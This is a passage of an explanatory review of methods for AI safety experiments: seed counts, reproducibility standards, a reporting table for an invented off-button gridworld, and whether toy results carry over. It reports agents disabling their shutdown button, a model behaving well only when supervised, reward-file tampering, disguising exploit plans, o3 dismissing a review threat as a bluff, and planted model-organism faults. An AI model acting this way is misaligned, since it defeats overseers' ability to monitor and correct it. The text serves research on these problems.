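If this is right, the larger model learned to behave well only when watched, which is a more serious failure than the smaller model's indifference. Çağatan and Zhao describe the same pattern at every size. The rewards are approximate, so to check this, someone would need to replay the episodes and count the shortcuts with and without a supervisor.

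Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration, since the models quickly find a rewarding habit and never try anything better. They tested several remedies, including a prompt that encouraged exploration, a longer history (ten steps), and a learning method that gives credit to individual steps. None prevented the failures. They also added a bonus for less predictable token choices, which made no difference at a strength of 0.01 and led the model to produce nonsense at 0.1.

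These tests don't rule out exploration-based remedies in general. The two bonus strengths differ by a factor of ten, and a strength between them might work. Every run also used groups of only four episodes. GRPO can reinforce a lap only if one of the four episodes contains it, so larger groups would be an obvious thing to try.

### Prompts as repeated measurements

Afrin and Shihab argue that test prompts are repeated measurements of one trained model, so, like episodes, they can't replace repeated training. Their experiment shows how much this matters when a study has few training runs.

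In one study, researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. One version used pairs from prompts on which several automatic judges disagreed, and the other used pairs from random prompts. The researchers trained both versions with three seeds and tested all the models on the same 120 prompts. A separate judge preferred the version trained on the disputed prompts by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 points on the three seeds.

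All three differences favour the same version, but three seeds can't establish much. The average difference is 0.023, with a 95% interval of −0.023 to 0.069. Afrin and Shihab also used a sign-flip test, which gives the probability of such a consistent result if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. All the signs agree in two of the eight possible patterns, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. With three seeds, this test can never give a lower value, however large the effect. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six seeds (2/64, or about 0.03).

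An analysis that pooled all the prompts gave a p-value of 0.41, but pooling is the wrong analysis for a claim about the training method. It often makes a result look too certain, though here it did the opposite. Afrin and Shihab conclude only that their experiment neither establishes a benefit nor rules out an important one.

Prompts are a suitable unit when the claim is about one particular model. If a developer wants to know how often the model it is about to release will disable an off button, testing that model on many varied prompts is the right approach. Variation between training runs matters when the claim is that a training method makes models safe.

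Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of training tasks for an 8-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. They trained one model on each source and tested it three times. Average scores ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%, a difference of 7.6 points. The error bars come from the three tests, so they don't include variation from retraining. Separately, the researchers report a run-to-run spread of 2.0 points and conclude that the choice of source matters.

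That comparison is a sensible check, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The range of eight results is wider than the typical difference between a result and the average. If repeated training gave a standard deviation of 2.0 points, eight equally good sources would typically show a range of about 5.7 points by chance. The best source was 4.3 points ahead of the next, so it may well be better, and retraining on those two sources would be worth a few more runs. The bottom six were within 2.1 points of each other, so their order means little.

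### When only one training run is affordable

A researcher who can afford only one large training run per condition can still publish useful results by claiming less. Suppose a large model trained with the off-button penalty disables the button in 2% of test episodes, and one trained without the penalty does so in 40%. With enough episodes, the researcher can confidently say that these two models behave differently. To claim that the penalty caused the difference, the researcher also needs an estimate of how much two models trained the same way would differ.

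Smaller models can provide a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. The researcher might train 20 small models with the penalty and 20 without it, and find a standard deviation of 10 points between seeds. If the large models vary by the same amount, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2). A 38-point gap is 2.7 times that, which is reasonable evidence that the penalty works. But one large run provides little evidence about rare failures.

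The assumption that large models behave like small ones also needs testing. The rewards in Absent Supervisor suggest that the 14B model learned to respond to the supervisor while the 7B model didn't, so a study of small models alone would have missed the more worrying behaviour. Training at two or three small sizes helps. If the effect and the spread stay about the same as the models grow, it is more plausible that they will hold at the next size, whereas a trend suggests that they may not.

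Varying the prompts is much cheaper than training, so there is little excuse for using only one. For the off-button gridworld, the researcher could list the features to vary before testing:

- the symbol for the button
- the order in which the prompt lists the moves
- whether the prompt states the goal
- whether it explains what the button does
- how many past steps the model can see

As in any parameter sweep, testing random combinations of these features would reveal failures that occur only when two changes coincide. Both models should face the same combinations, so that neither is tested on harder wordings. The researcher should report the failure rate for each wording, because an average of 2% could mean that one wording in fifty always leads the model to disable the button.

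The researcher should also test models from several developers. The four model sizes that Çağatan and Zhao trained all belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and Raoof and colleagues started from Qwen3 models. Models in one family tend to share training data and methods, so testing four sizes is closer to one independent test than to four. Results can differ a great deal between families. In the off-switch environment, both Qwen3 models had hidden rewards above 30, while both OpenAI models scored below zero.

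## What must be reported and released so that others can repeat the study?

A second research team usually does the work of checking a result with other models or in someone else's gridworld. That team has to know exactly what the first one did, and published papers often leave too much out. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) describes an eight-year effort to repeat 193 experiments from influential cancer-biology papers. The researchers could repeat only 50, and the effects they found were on average 85% smaller than the originals. None of the original papers included a protocol detailed enough to follow.

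Simulation studies should be much easier to repeat, because the program is a complete protocol. But authors don't always release the program, and rerunning it establishes less than it might seem to.

### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means running the original code again and getting the original result. Reveron-Fonseca did this when he repeated six pilot runs and got bit-for-bit identical weights. Replication means testing the claim again with new runs, new code or a new environment.

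Rerunning the original code also repeats any mistakes in it. Suppose the scoring program for the off-button gridworld checks the button at the end of each episode, just after the environment has reset it. The program will record a failure rate of 0% for every agent, including those that other people train with the same code. A team that writes its own program from the description in the paper will probably get different results, and comparing the two programs should reveal the error.

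Replications rarely match the original exactly, so researchers need to decide what counts as a match. *Using the ODD protocol and NetLogo to replicate agent-based models* (Grimm, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels from earlier work on simulations: identical numbers, similar distributions of results, and the same relationship between inputs and outputs.

Suppose the original off-button study found 2 unsafe agents out of 30 with a penalty and 25 out of 30 without one. A second team, using its own code, finds 5 out of 30 and 24 out of 30. If the two programs were equivalent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 2 and 5 about 42% of the time. The results are compatible, and the penalty clearly reduces the number of unsafe agents in both studies. Before seeing its results, the second team should decide how closely they must match the original, since almost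 any outcome resembles the original in some way.

### What existing standards cover

The most widely used standard is the ODD protocol, which modellers use to describe simulations of populations of simple actors. ODD stands for "overview, design concepts, details". A description that follows the protocol has seven elements, which the table applies to the off-button gridworld.

| ODD element | In the off-button gridworld |
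|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | To test whether a penalty stops agents from learning to disable their off button |
| Entities, state variables and scales | One agent, one supervisor and a seven-by-seven grid; the agent's position, the step number and the state of the button |
| Process overview and scheduling | The order of events within each step |
| Design concepts | What the agent observes, how it learns and which events are random |
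| Initialization | The starting cell, a working button and random network weights |
| Input data | None, because no outside data enter the simulation |
| Submodels | The exact rules for movement, reward, the penalty and learning |

The third element is easy to overlook. Suppose an untrained agent wanders into the dead end on its fourth step, just as the supervisor presses the button. The agent escapes the shutdown if the program updates the button first, but the episode ends if the program carries out the press first. Two teams reading the same paper could choose different orders, which would give their agents different early experiences.

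ODD describes a model rather than the experiments that researchers run on it. *Describing simulation experiments* (Grimm, 2020), a supplement to ODD, provides a separate checklist for those experiments. Authors report how they adjusted the model's parameters, which independent data they compared it with, how they did the sensitivity analysis, and how they set up each experiment, including the parameter ranges, stopping conditions and number of runs. The supplement also encourages modellers to look for conditions under which their own model's explanation fails. The checklist doesn't require authors to justify the number of runs, show the result of each run or list the runs they excluded.

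Two other standards come from neighbouring fields. STRESS, for simulation studies in areas such as operational research, also covers the software, the computer and access to the code. ADEMP, for studies that test statistical methods on simulated data, stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. An estimand is the quantity a study aims to estimate. Naming the estimand would be useful in the off-button study, because the average failure rate and the share of unsafe agents can be very different. Neither standard covers how researchers tune a learning agent.

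Machine-learning conferences do cover tuning in their reporting checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced the ML Reproducibility Checklist in 2019, and three other major conferences later adopted it, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). It covers training details, including seeds, hyperparameter sweeps and hardware. NeurIPS's current, broader checklist also covers limitations, access to code and error bars. Authors have to say what their error bars represent, but they can still calculate them over test episodes even when the claim is about a training method.

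For a language model, the details of testing matter as well as those of training. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports in which the same model's scores on the same programming benchmark differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable. They propose that authors report the version of the benchmark, the scaffold and its limits, the model's settings, the cost, and a count of each type of failure. They also ask for the date of the test, since the same name can later refer to a different model.

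None of these standards is specifically for toy-environment studies of safety. A researcher could follow all of them without reporting the worst run or showing the hidden reward alongside the observed one. Researchers therefore have to combine parts of several standards and add the safety metrics themselves.

### How often results survive repetition

Grimm and colleagues tested how well ODD supports replication. In 2009, modellers chose 18 simulations that they had not helped develop, from fields including ecology, epidemiology and game theory. They rewrote each description using ODD, programmed the model in NetLogo, a simple language for such simulations, and tried to replicate at least one main result. This took 2 to 12 working days per model, with an average of 5.

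The article reports success for 15 of the 18 models, but its table lists 14 successes, 2 partial successes and 2 failures. "Success" means that the main results matched qualitatively, which is the weakest of the three levels.

The table also shows how much a complete description matters. The modellers found no gaps in the original descriptions of ten models and replicated all ten. The other eight descriptions lacked something important, such as parameter values, equations or the order of events, and the modellers fully replicated only four of those models. If gaps made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that all four failed or partial replications would fall among those eight. The link may be weaker than it looks, though, because a modeller whose replication fails has more reason to search the original description for gaps.

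The experiment can't show how much ODD contributed, because no comparison group worked without it. The models were also fairly simple. Grimm and colleagues describe another team that rebuilt a more complex model in NetLogo and could not match the original at any of the three levels. That team then rebuilt its NetLogo version on a second platform, and those results didn't match either.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published language models trained to solve mathematics problems. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. They ran it ten times per model on the same hardware and software.

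Several of the models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that scored 28.7%. Three of them, the OpenRS models, were trained further with reinforcement learning, and their developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and none of the differences was significant. Given the spread that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, ten runs per model had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 9 points, so the retest was large enough to detect gains of the reported size.

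Other results held up. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0% and kept its lead on the following year's problems, 30.3% to 22.3%. Models trained on worked solutions from larger models also improved consistently. One of them, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, compared with 12.3% for a standard model of the same size and family.

The tests covered mathematics rather than safety. They used finished models, so the results can't show what would happen if someone repeated the OpenRS training.

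Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran identical tests on five computing clusters. One model's scores differed by up to 8 points between clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of that difference may be ordinary noise. If changing the machine acts like drawing new random numbers, the five clusters' ten-run averages would typically span 4 or 5 points. Either way, a second team that gets a score 5 points lower on its own machines has not necessarily refuted the original result.

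Tomilin and colleagues rebuilt a safe reinforcement learning task from Safety-Gymnasium in their faster simulator, CRAX. In the task, a four-legged robot has to move forward without exceeding 2.62 metres per second. They trained agents in both versions with the same type of learning method, ten seeds and 2 million steps. They describe this as a comparison between two implementations of a task, because the simulators handle ground contact differently and the learning programs differ in details such as network size.

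The final results agreed, with the reward settling near 3,000 and the cost hovering around the limit of 25 in both versions. During training, however, the CRAX agents reached their final level after about 1.0 million steps instead of 1.9 million, and they exceeded the cost limit by less. This replication would therefore support a claim about how safely the finished robot moves, but it might not support one about how much harm the robot does while learning. Tomilin and colleagues compared only this task in this way. They had deliberately made the other tasks they took from Safety-Gymnasium harder, so scores on those aren't comparable.

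*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extends Turner and colleagues' gridworld penalty for side effects to larger worlds. It replaces the many other goals in the original penalty with a single one that the agent learns for itself. The extended method also discouraged side effects, but the study did not repeat the gridworld experiment because it changed both the method and the environment. If the extension had failed, researchers could not have told which change was responsible.

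*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* comes closer to an outside check. It compares Turner and colleagues' measure of side effects with a rival measure in tests for three specific bad incentives. One of these is a failure to distinguish between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred. With a suitable baseline, both measures avoided all three. This supports Turner and colleagues' measure on a few chosen problems, but it doesn't test whether new code would reproduce the original gridworld results.

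### Runs that disappear from the score

To replicate a study, a team also needs to know what happened to the runs that went wrong. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents. None reported, alongside the main score, how many runs had failed, produced an error or been skipped. Most dropped these runs without any visible count. Others included them in the score as ordinary results, or recorded them in a log that readers would have to find.

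Suppose a researcher tests a language model on 100 episodes of the off-button gridworld. The model leaves the button alone in 80 episodes and disables it in 8, and the program crashes in the other 12. The failure rate is 8% if the scoring program counts crashes as safe, 9.1% (8 out of 88) if it drops them, and 20% if it counts them as unsafe. Dropping them would be reasonable if the crashes had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. But if the program tends to crash when the model enters the dead end, many of the missing episodes would have been unsafe.

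Errors can affect training too. Masters and colleagues found that when the code that calculates a reward fails, one training library records a reward of zero, while another treats the reward as missing. In the off-button gridworld, an agent normally loses a point at each step, so a zero would be a small bonus, and the agent might even learn to cause the error.

Masters and colleagues documented 37 cases in which two programs could produce different success rates, costs or running times from comparable evidence. The largest gap in success rates was 24.6 percentage points, but it came from using different prompt templates, which change what the model reads, so it isn't purely a matter of scoring. A better example comes from outputs that they rescored without running any model. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under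 another.

One proposal is to publish a "rollout card" with each study. A rollout is the complete record of one episode, including what the agent observed and did, how the environment responded, and whether the episode ended normally. The card includes these records, the rules used to score them, and a list of everything those rules left out. If researchers can't release some of the material, they note on the card what is missing and why.

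Researchers can also use the saved records to answer questions that the original researchers didn't ask. Masters and colleagues reanalysed records from a study of how safely agents use software tools and found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls, which nobody could have discovered from the published scores.

Masters and colleagues audited general-purpose code, and toy safety studies may handle errors better or worse. But there is little reason not to publish complete records of toy studies, because the logs are small. If 60 off-button agents each play 1,000 evaluation episodes and take one of the two usual routes, the log will contain fewer than a million steps, each with only a few numbers, and will fit easily on any laptop.

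### Requiring evidence for frontier safety claims

Safety claims about the most capable AI models are harder to check because the evidence may be commercially sensitive or dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to set requirements for papers that claim, for example, that such a model is safe enough to release. Authors would list each claim, state exactly which system they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure.

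At the public level, authors would release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version so that anyone could rerun the test. If publication would create a serious risk, they could instead show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, who would judge whether it supports the claim. If that were also impossible, the authors could mention the result as background but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

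These rules wouldn't cover most toy studies. The proposal applies to general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and to smaller ones when a paper concerns dangerous abilities such as cyberattack, self-replication or strategic deception. A small network in the off-button gridworld wouldn't qualify, but a text game in which a large model can deceive its overseers might well qualify, even if the paper reports that the model behaved honestly.

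Publishing a test for help with biological weapons could itself help someone build one, so critics may object that a reproducibility rule is incompatible with secrecy. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that independent experts can examine sensitive evidence in private, as they already do in medical ethics and for some security research. This answers the objection to compulsory publication, but private review isn't replication. A panel could approve a well-documented test without rerunning it, and outsiders would have to trust the panel's judgement.

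The panel could also leak the material or favour the companies it reviews, because few people have the necessary expertise and many of them have worked with those companies. The proposal would limit membership to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, bar anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the previous five years, and record who opened each file. These rules would reduce the risk but shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

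Companies might respond by publishing their safety claims on their own websites instead. Vishwarupe and colleagues think the prestige of peer review would keep them submitting to the conference. That seems optimistic, because a company can announce a model to millions of people without a conference.

The amount of work required is uncertain. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that most authors would need only minutes to confirm that the rules don't apply to them, and that the rest might need several hours. These estimates cover filling in the forms, but not preparing code for outsiders or running enough repetitions to calculate a meaningful interval. Confidential review would also need secure computers and legal agreements that NeurIPS doesn't have, so the proposal would begin with at most five papers a year.

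The proposed questions would require authors to give a confidence interval for every numerical safety claim, but not to say whether they repeated the training or only the test to obtain it. This omission matters for toy studies as well.

### Whether checklists become box-ticking

People often complain that authors tick "yes" to every question on a checklist and change nothing about their research. The complaint has some merit, because a study with three seeds, an untuned baseline and a faulty scoring program could still disclose all of its methods perfectly. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi do not claim that disclosure implies a trustworthy result. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams note that more NeurIPS papers now mention GitHub, a site where researchers share code, but that this doesn't show how easily anyone could repeat the work.

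Scoring papers on their disclosures can also produce odd results. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave eight papers on agent benchmarks an average of 0.38 out of 1, and none reported the cost of running its tests. But the original SWE-bench paper received a zero for not describing its scaffold, even though it had tested models with a simple prompt and no scaffold in the usual sense. The two researchers acknowledge that another auditor might have marked the item "not applicable". A rigid checklist could push authors to write something irrelevant to avoid a zero.

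Disclosure is useful because a reader can't object to three seeds without knowing how many were used. The wording of a checklist question makes a large difference. "Did you report the number of seeds?" can be answered with a tick, while "How many seeds did you use, and why that number?" requires a figure and a reason that a reviewer can challenge.

Someone can also test the answers. Grimm and colleagues recommend giving the description to a person who doesn't know the model, and separately reprogramming the model's more complex parts in another language. A reviewer of a toy study could also rerun one randomly chosen seed, which few reviewers could do for a large language model. The rerun would expose missing files or undocumented settings, and at the speed of Reveron-Fonseca's laptop experiment it would take less than seven minutes.

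### A reporting table for the off-button study

The table below synthesizes the standards and problems described so far, but it is not an established standard. Its entries describe an invented study that compares agents trained with and without a 30-point penalty. The study needs 420 training runs, including those for tuning and the parameter sweep. These would take about 46 hours on a laptop like Reveron-Fonseca's. If a paper on the study also claimed to explain why the penalty works, the table would need a row for its control experiments.

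| Item | Entry for the off-button study | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Training with a 30-point penalty makes agents disable the button less often. The main measure is each agent's failure rate over 1,000 evaluation episodes. An agent above 1% counts as unsafe. | Whether the evidence fits a claim about a training method |
| Environment | Seven-by-seven grid; 10 steps to the goal, or 14 by way of the button; 50 points for the goal and −1 per step; a button press after step 4 in half of the episodes. The appendix gives every rule and the order of events. | Whether a program written from the description behaves the same way |
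| Seeds, and why that number | 30 training seeds per version (101 to 130). If failure rates have a standard deviation of 44 points between seeds, this gives at least 80% power to detect a 35-point difference. | Whether the study was large enough for its claim |
| Tuning | 12 combinations of learning rate and exploration for each version, with five seeds each (1 to 5). The researcher chose the combination with the highest observed reward. | Whether both versions received equal effort, and whether the final seeds were new |
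| Sweep ranges | Penalties of 0, 10, 20 and 30 points, with button presses in 30%, 50% and 70% of episodes; 20 runs per combination. With a 30-point penalty and presses in 70% of episodes, 2 of 20 agents were unsafe. | Where the penalty stops working |
| Exclusions | 60 final runs started and 60 finished. One stopped when the disk filled up, and the researcher restarted it with the same seed. No run was left out because of its score. | Whether missing runs could have changed the result |
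| Per-seed results | With the penalty: failure rates of 98%, 40% and 1%, and 27 agents at 0%. Two of 30 were unsafe (95% interval 0.8% to 22%). Without it: 25 of 30 were unsafe (65% to 94%). A data file lists every agent's failure rate and goal-reaching rate. | Whether the average hides a few very bad agents, or agents that never reach the goal |
| Code and logs | Code for training, scoring and analysis; exact software versions and processor type; the trained weights; every step of all 60,000 evaluation episodes. | Whether the code gives the published numbers, and whether another scoring rule would change them |
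| Scope | Small networks in one gridworld, trained for 200,000 steps. The paper makes no claim about longer training, other environments or language models. | Whether the abstract and conclusion stay within these limits |

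## Does a result from a toy environment carry over to a realistic system?

According to the scope row of the reporting table, the off-button study covers only small networks in one gridworld. Most readers, however, will want to know whether a similar penalty would stop a deployed AI system from interfering with the people who oversee it, which is a question of external validity.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments with human participants, uses a standard social-science definition of external validity as whether a cause-and-effect relationship still holds when the people, settings, treatments and outcomes change. In a toy-environment study, agents take the place of people. Under the guidelines, each study should state which populations, tasks and settings its findings are meant to cover, and what evidence would be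 needed to extend them. For example, a paper on the off-button gridworld might claim that the penalty works for small reward-trained agents in similar gridworlds, and state that extending the claim would require tests on agents that can hide what they do.

### What a deployed system adds

| Difference | Off-button gridworld | Deployed AI agent | How the result could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Learns a route by trial and error | Can plan and write programs | It may find a way round the penalty |
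| Range of actions | Four moves | Any command its software tools accept | There may be many ways to interfere, and the penalty may cover only one |
| Length of tasks | 10 to 14 steps on the usual routes | Hours of work | A rare action has more chances to occur |
| Training history | Random starting weights and one reward | Training on human text, then several further kinds of training | Existing habits may strengthen or weaken the effect |
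| Other agents | A supervisor that follows a fixed rule | People and AI systems that react | Another agent may interfere on its behalf |
| Recognising a test | No concept of a test | May notice that a scenario is artificial | It may behave well only during tests |

Some of these differences have large effects even when the agent's tendencies stay the same. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of interfering with its overseers at each step, independently of the other steps. It will interfere at least once in about 1.4% of 14-step episodes but in over 99% of 5,000-step tasks.

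Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list similar simplifications in simulations of several language-model agents. Researchers test one agent alone, limit its tools, use game-like scenarios, stop after a short time, and supply tidy inputs instead of messy real-world information. Each simplification makes testing feasible, but together they can hide much of how agents would behave in a realistic system. For instance, an agent that is greedy in a stylised bargaining game may not be greedy in a real negotiation over resources. *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently from human drivers.

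### The argument for carry-over

In *How to keep it adequate*, Troost, Huber and colleagues (2022) treat any conclusion from a simulation as an argument, and validation as the work of supporting its premises. Their subject is simulated populations, such as farming households, but the approach suits toy environments too. An argument that a toy result carries over has three premises:

1. The toy world contains the causes that produce the effect.
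2. The realistic system contains the same causes.
3. Nothing that the realistic system adds cancels or reverses the effect.

If all three are true, the effect should appear in the realistic system, although its size may differ.

Researchers can test the first premise inside the toy world, with the controls and sweeps described earlier. If the penalty works by removing the agent's incentive to disable the button, failures should become common beyond the calculated threshold at which the agent gains from disabling it. Even a good fit may not establish the premise, because two explanations can predict the same behaviour in every situation tested. Troost and colleagues call this a problem of identifiability. For example, agents that have learned to avoid the button and agents that never found it behave alike until a researcher starts them beside it.

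The second premise needs evidence from outside the toy world. According to Troost and colleagues, a researcher can assume that an observed pattern will continue if the new situation belongs to the same population as the observed ones, but has to rely on knowledge of the system's internal workings if it differs in kind, as farming after climate change differs from farming before it. A deployed language model differs in kind from a small gridworld network, so training 3,000 gridworld agents instead of 30 would add almost no evidence that the result carries over. The researcher needs to know whether the larger system's training ever rewarded interference with oversight, and whether a penalty would apply to the behaviour that matters.

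People often argue that toy results carry over by pointing to similarities between the two settings. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) argue that techniques from deceptive game-playing agents transfer directly to fraud and disinformation. They base this on a review of 18 papers, in which they found shared training methods, objectives and patterns of interaction. These similarities make transfer plausible and may justify precautions. But a player who has agreed to a bluffing game differs from a bank customer who expects honesty, and only a test with both could show whether the same technique deceives both.

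The third premise is the hardest to support, because nobody can list everything a realistic system adds, and even one addition can reverse a result. The off-button gridworld subtracts a penalty of *w* points every time an agent disables the button, but a real monitoring system would miss some cases. If it catches a share *c* of them, disabling the button earns 36 − *cw* points on average, compared with 18 for leaving it alone. A penalty of 20 points is enough to make disabling the button the worse choice when the monitor catches every case. When it catches 80%, the expected penalty falls to 16 points, and disabling the button becomes the better choice, with an average of 20 points.

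A more capable agent might also learn to avoid detection. *The Singapore Consensus* describes a model that exploited flaws in how its programming work was scored. When its developer trained it not to plan these exploits, it learned to disguise its plans instead. A gridworld agent can't respond to a penalty this way if it has only one, fully visible way to disable its button.

### What small worlds do well and what they leave out

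The best argument for toy environments is that they let researchers identify causes. A researcher can retrain the agent 60 times, changing only the penalty, and calculate in advance what a perfect learner would do. With a deployed model, thousands of choices about data and training could explain a behaviour, and varying them all would be too expensive.

Making an experiment more realistic doesn't necessarily make its findings more general. Reid and colleagues point out that a detailed simulation may resemble real systems in general but be harder to match to any particular one. A simulated office with invented staff and emails may be nearly as unlike a given company as a gridworld is, and the extra detail makes it harder to work out why an agent failed.

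The strongest argument against toy environments is that designers can build the result into them. In the off-button gridworld, disabling the button gives twice the reward of leaving it alone, and the route to it starts two steps from the agent, so it is hardly surprising that agents learn to take it. The design assumes that real training also rewards interference, and more runs in the gridworld can't test that assumption.

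Troost and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that a simulation built from known parts can still produce new information, because people can't easily foresee how the parts will interact. Someone who knows the gridworld's rules still can't easily predict how many agents will find the dead end in 200,000 steps, or how many will still disable the button when the penalty is slightly above the threshold. But these are findings about learning, and they don't test the assumption about real incentives. Toy environments are therefore much better for testing causes than for estimating how often a failure will happen in deployment.

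### Demonstration papers

Some experiments put a real language model in an artificial situation to show that a dangerous behaviour can occur. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), for example, researchers trained a model on a series of increasingly serious kinds of misbehaviour, then gave it access to a file that calculated its reward. In rare cases, the model edited the file to increase its reward, often telling the user that it had done so. It didn't do this without the training.

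Such demonstrations avoid some of the problems of gridworlds because the model has broad abilities and has learned from human text, but the scenario and the training are artificial. Readers who already expect advanced AI to tamper with its reward may find the result convincing, while sceptics may object that the researchers gave the model access to a conveniently named file. Both can accept the narrow conclusion that this training can produce this behaviour.

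The experiment can't show how common the behaviour would be after ordinary training, because the researchers chose the training to bring it out. The set-up is also elaborate, which makes it unclear which parts matter. A useful follow-up would remove one stage of the training at a time and give the file a less obvious name. If the tampering still occurred after these changes, it would be harder to dismiss as a product of the scenario.

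### A toy environment built to explain a large model

Researchers can also start with a behaviour in a large model and build a toy environment to study it. The forum post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes one such case from the development of OpenAI's o3. During reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, the model increasingly wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. It often recognised such tests correctly but misbehaved anyway. It seemed more concerned with how its answer would be graded than with whether the situation was real.

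In the toy environment, the prompt contains an instruction and a hint that an odd number will earn a reward, and the model can follow the hint only by disobeying the instruction. The researchers compared versions from early and late in training with the released o3. The late version followed the hint most often. It did so when the reward field had names such as "score" or "grade", but not when the name implied something bad, such as "cost". This makes it less likely that the model was acting on any conspicuous hint.

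The late version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was a bluff. Rewording the instructions changed the rates considerably, but the late version's rate remained the highest of the three.

The researchers had already seen the behaviour in the large model, so they had much better evidence for the second premise than a gridworld study would provide. The toy world helped them rule out explanations such as simple confusion. But all three versions come from the development of one model, so the results can't show whether the same kind of training usually has this effect.

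The comments below the post also show that researchers can agree on a behaviour but disagree about its cause. One commenter argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would be unlikely to cheat so openly, so this one is probably seeking only reward in the current episode. The reply is that a model could also seek reward as a means to some other goal, and that this model's long, convoluted reasoning makes the two hard to tell apart. This is another case of the identifiability problem, and researchers would need a situation in which the two explanations predict different choices to separate them.

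### Model organisms and their resemblance to natural faults

The same question arises for model organisms, which are AI models that researchers deliberately give a known fault so they can study it. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that outside groups can build them to audit safety methods that companies use internally. Their main advantage is that researchers know what the fault is, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

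In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made 61 of these "model organisms" from two base models, using seven training methods. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the organisms showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to detect.

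The researchers then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the organisms, but only 10.8% of the time on average when the researchers had blended the quirk into an ordinary stage of the model's training.

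Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "students" on text written by other models with the quirks. When a trained organism had written the text, the oracle identified the student's quirk only 16.3% of the time. A developer who tested the oracle on one convenient kind of organism could greatly overestimate how well it would find faults elsewhere.

Training seeds probably don't explain these differences. Changing the order of the training data had little effect on the results, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake quirk. That quirk was hard to detect in most versions, which left less room for variation. The models had about a billion weights each, so the exact percentages may not apply to large models with dangerous faults. Even in those models, equal behaviour wouldn't guarantee that two organisms are equally good tests of an auditing method.

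Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a good model organism. It should show the planted behaviour in the intended circumstances but not in others, and it should keep the abilities of the model it came from. Its written reasoning and internal activity should also look natural, without obvious traces of the extra training.

Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to 80 released model organisms that use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The organisms scored 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation and 46.7% for natural reasoning. In one example, an organism trained to answer with a single word did not explain its answer when asked. An auditor would learn little from questioning it, but only because the training had damaged its ability to explain itself. When Wang and colleagues retrained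 the organisms on pairs of better and worse answers, both scores recovered significantly.

Wang and colleagues also reanalysed 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* using the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it most favours. The lens revealed more about the quirk in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that blended, more realistic training often hides a quirk, because the two studies use different standards of realism. Szablewski and colleagues imitated the way a fault might arise, while Wang and colleagues measured how closely the finished organism resembled the original model. The 19 organisms share only three quirks, so they provide far fewer than 19 independent tests.

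The relationship between a model organism's abilities and how much it reveals about its fault can even change direction. Wang and colleagues trained a larger model to make biased medical decisions based on a patient's gender, age or race, and audited 163 versions. Race-biased versions with better medical accuracy revealed more about their bias, while gender-biased versions with better conversation skills revealed less. The criteria can help researchers reject a damaged organism, but researchers can't yet use them to predict how easy it would be to find a fault that arose naturally. Researchers who use the criteria also assume that a naturally faulty model would otherwise resemble the original, which may be wrong if the fault developed during long further training.

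### Findings that carried over and findings that did not

The reward loop in Boat Race appeared in small networks and again in the language models that Çağatan and Zhao trained. The environment stayed almost the same, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the loop would appear in a realistic task.

Turner and colleagues' penalty for side effects carried over to larger environments only in a modified form. This is evidence for the general idea but not for the original version.

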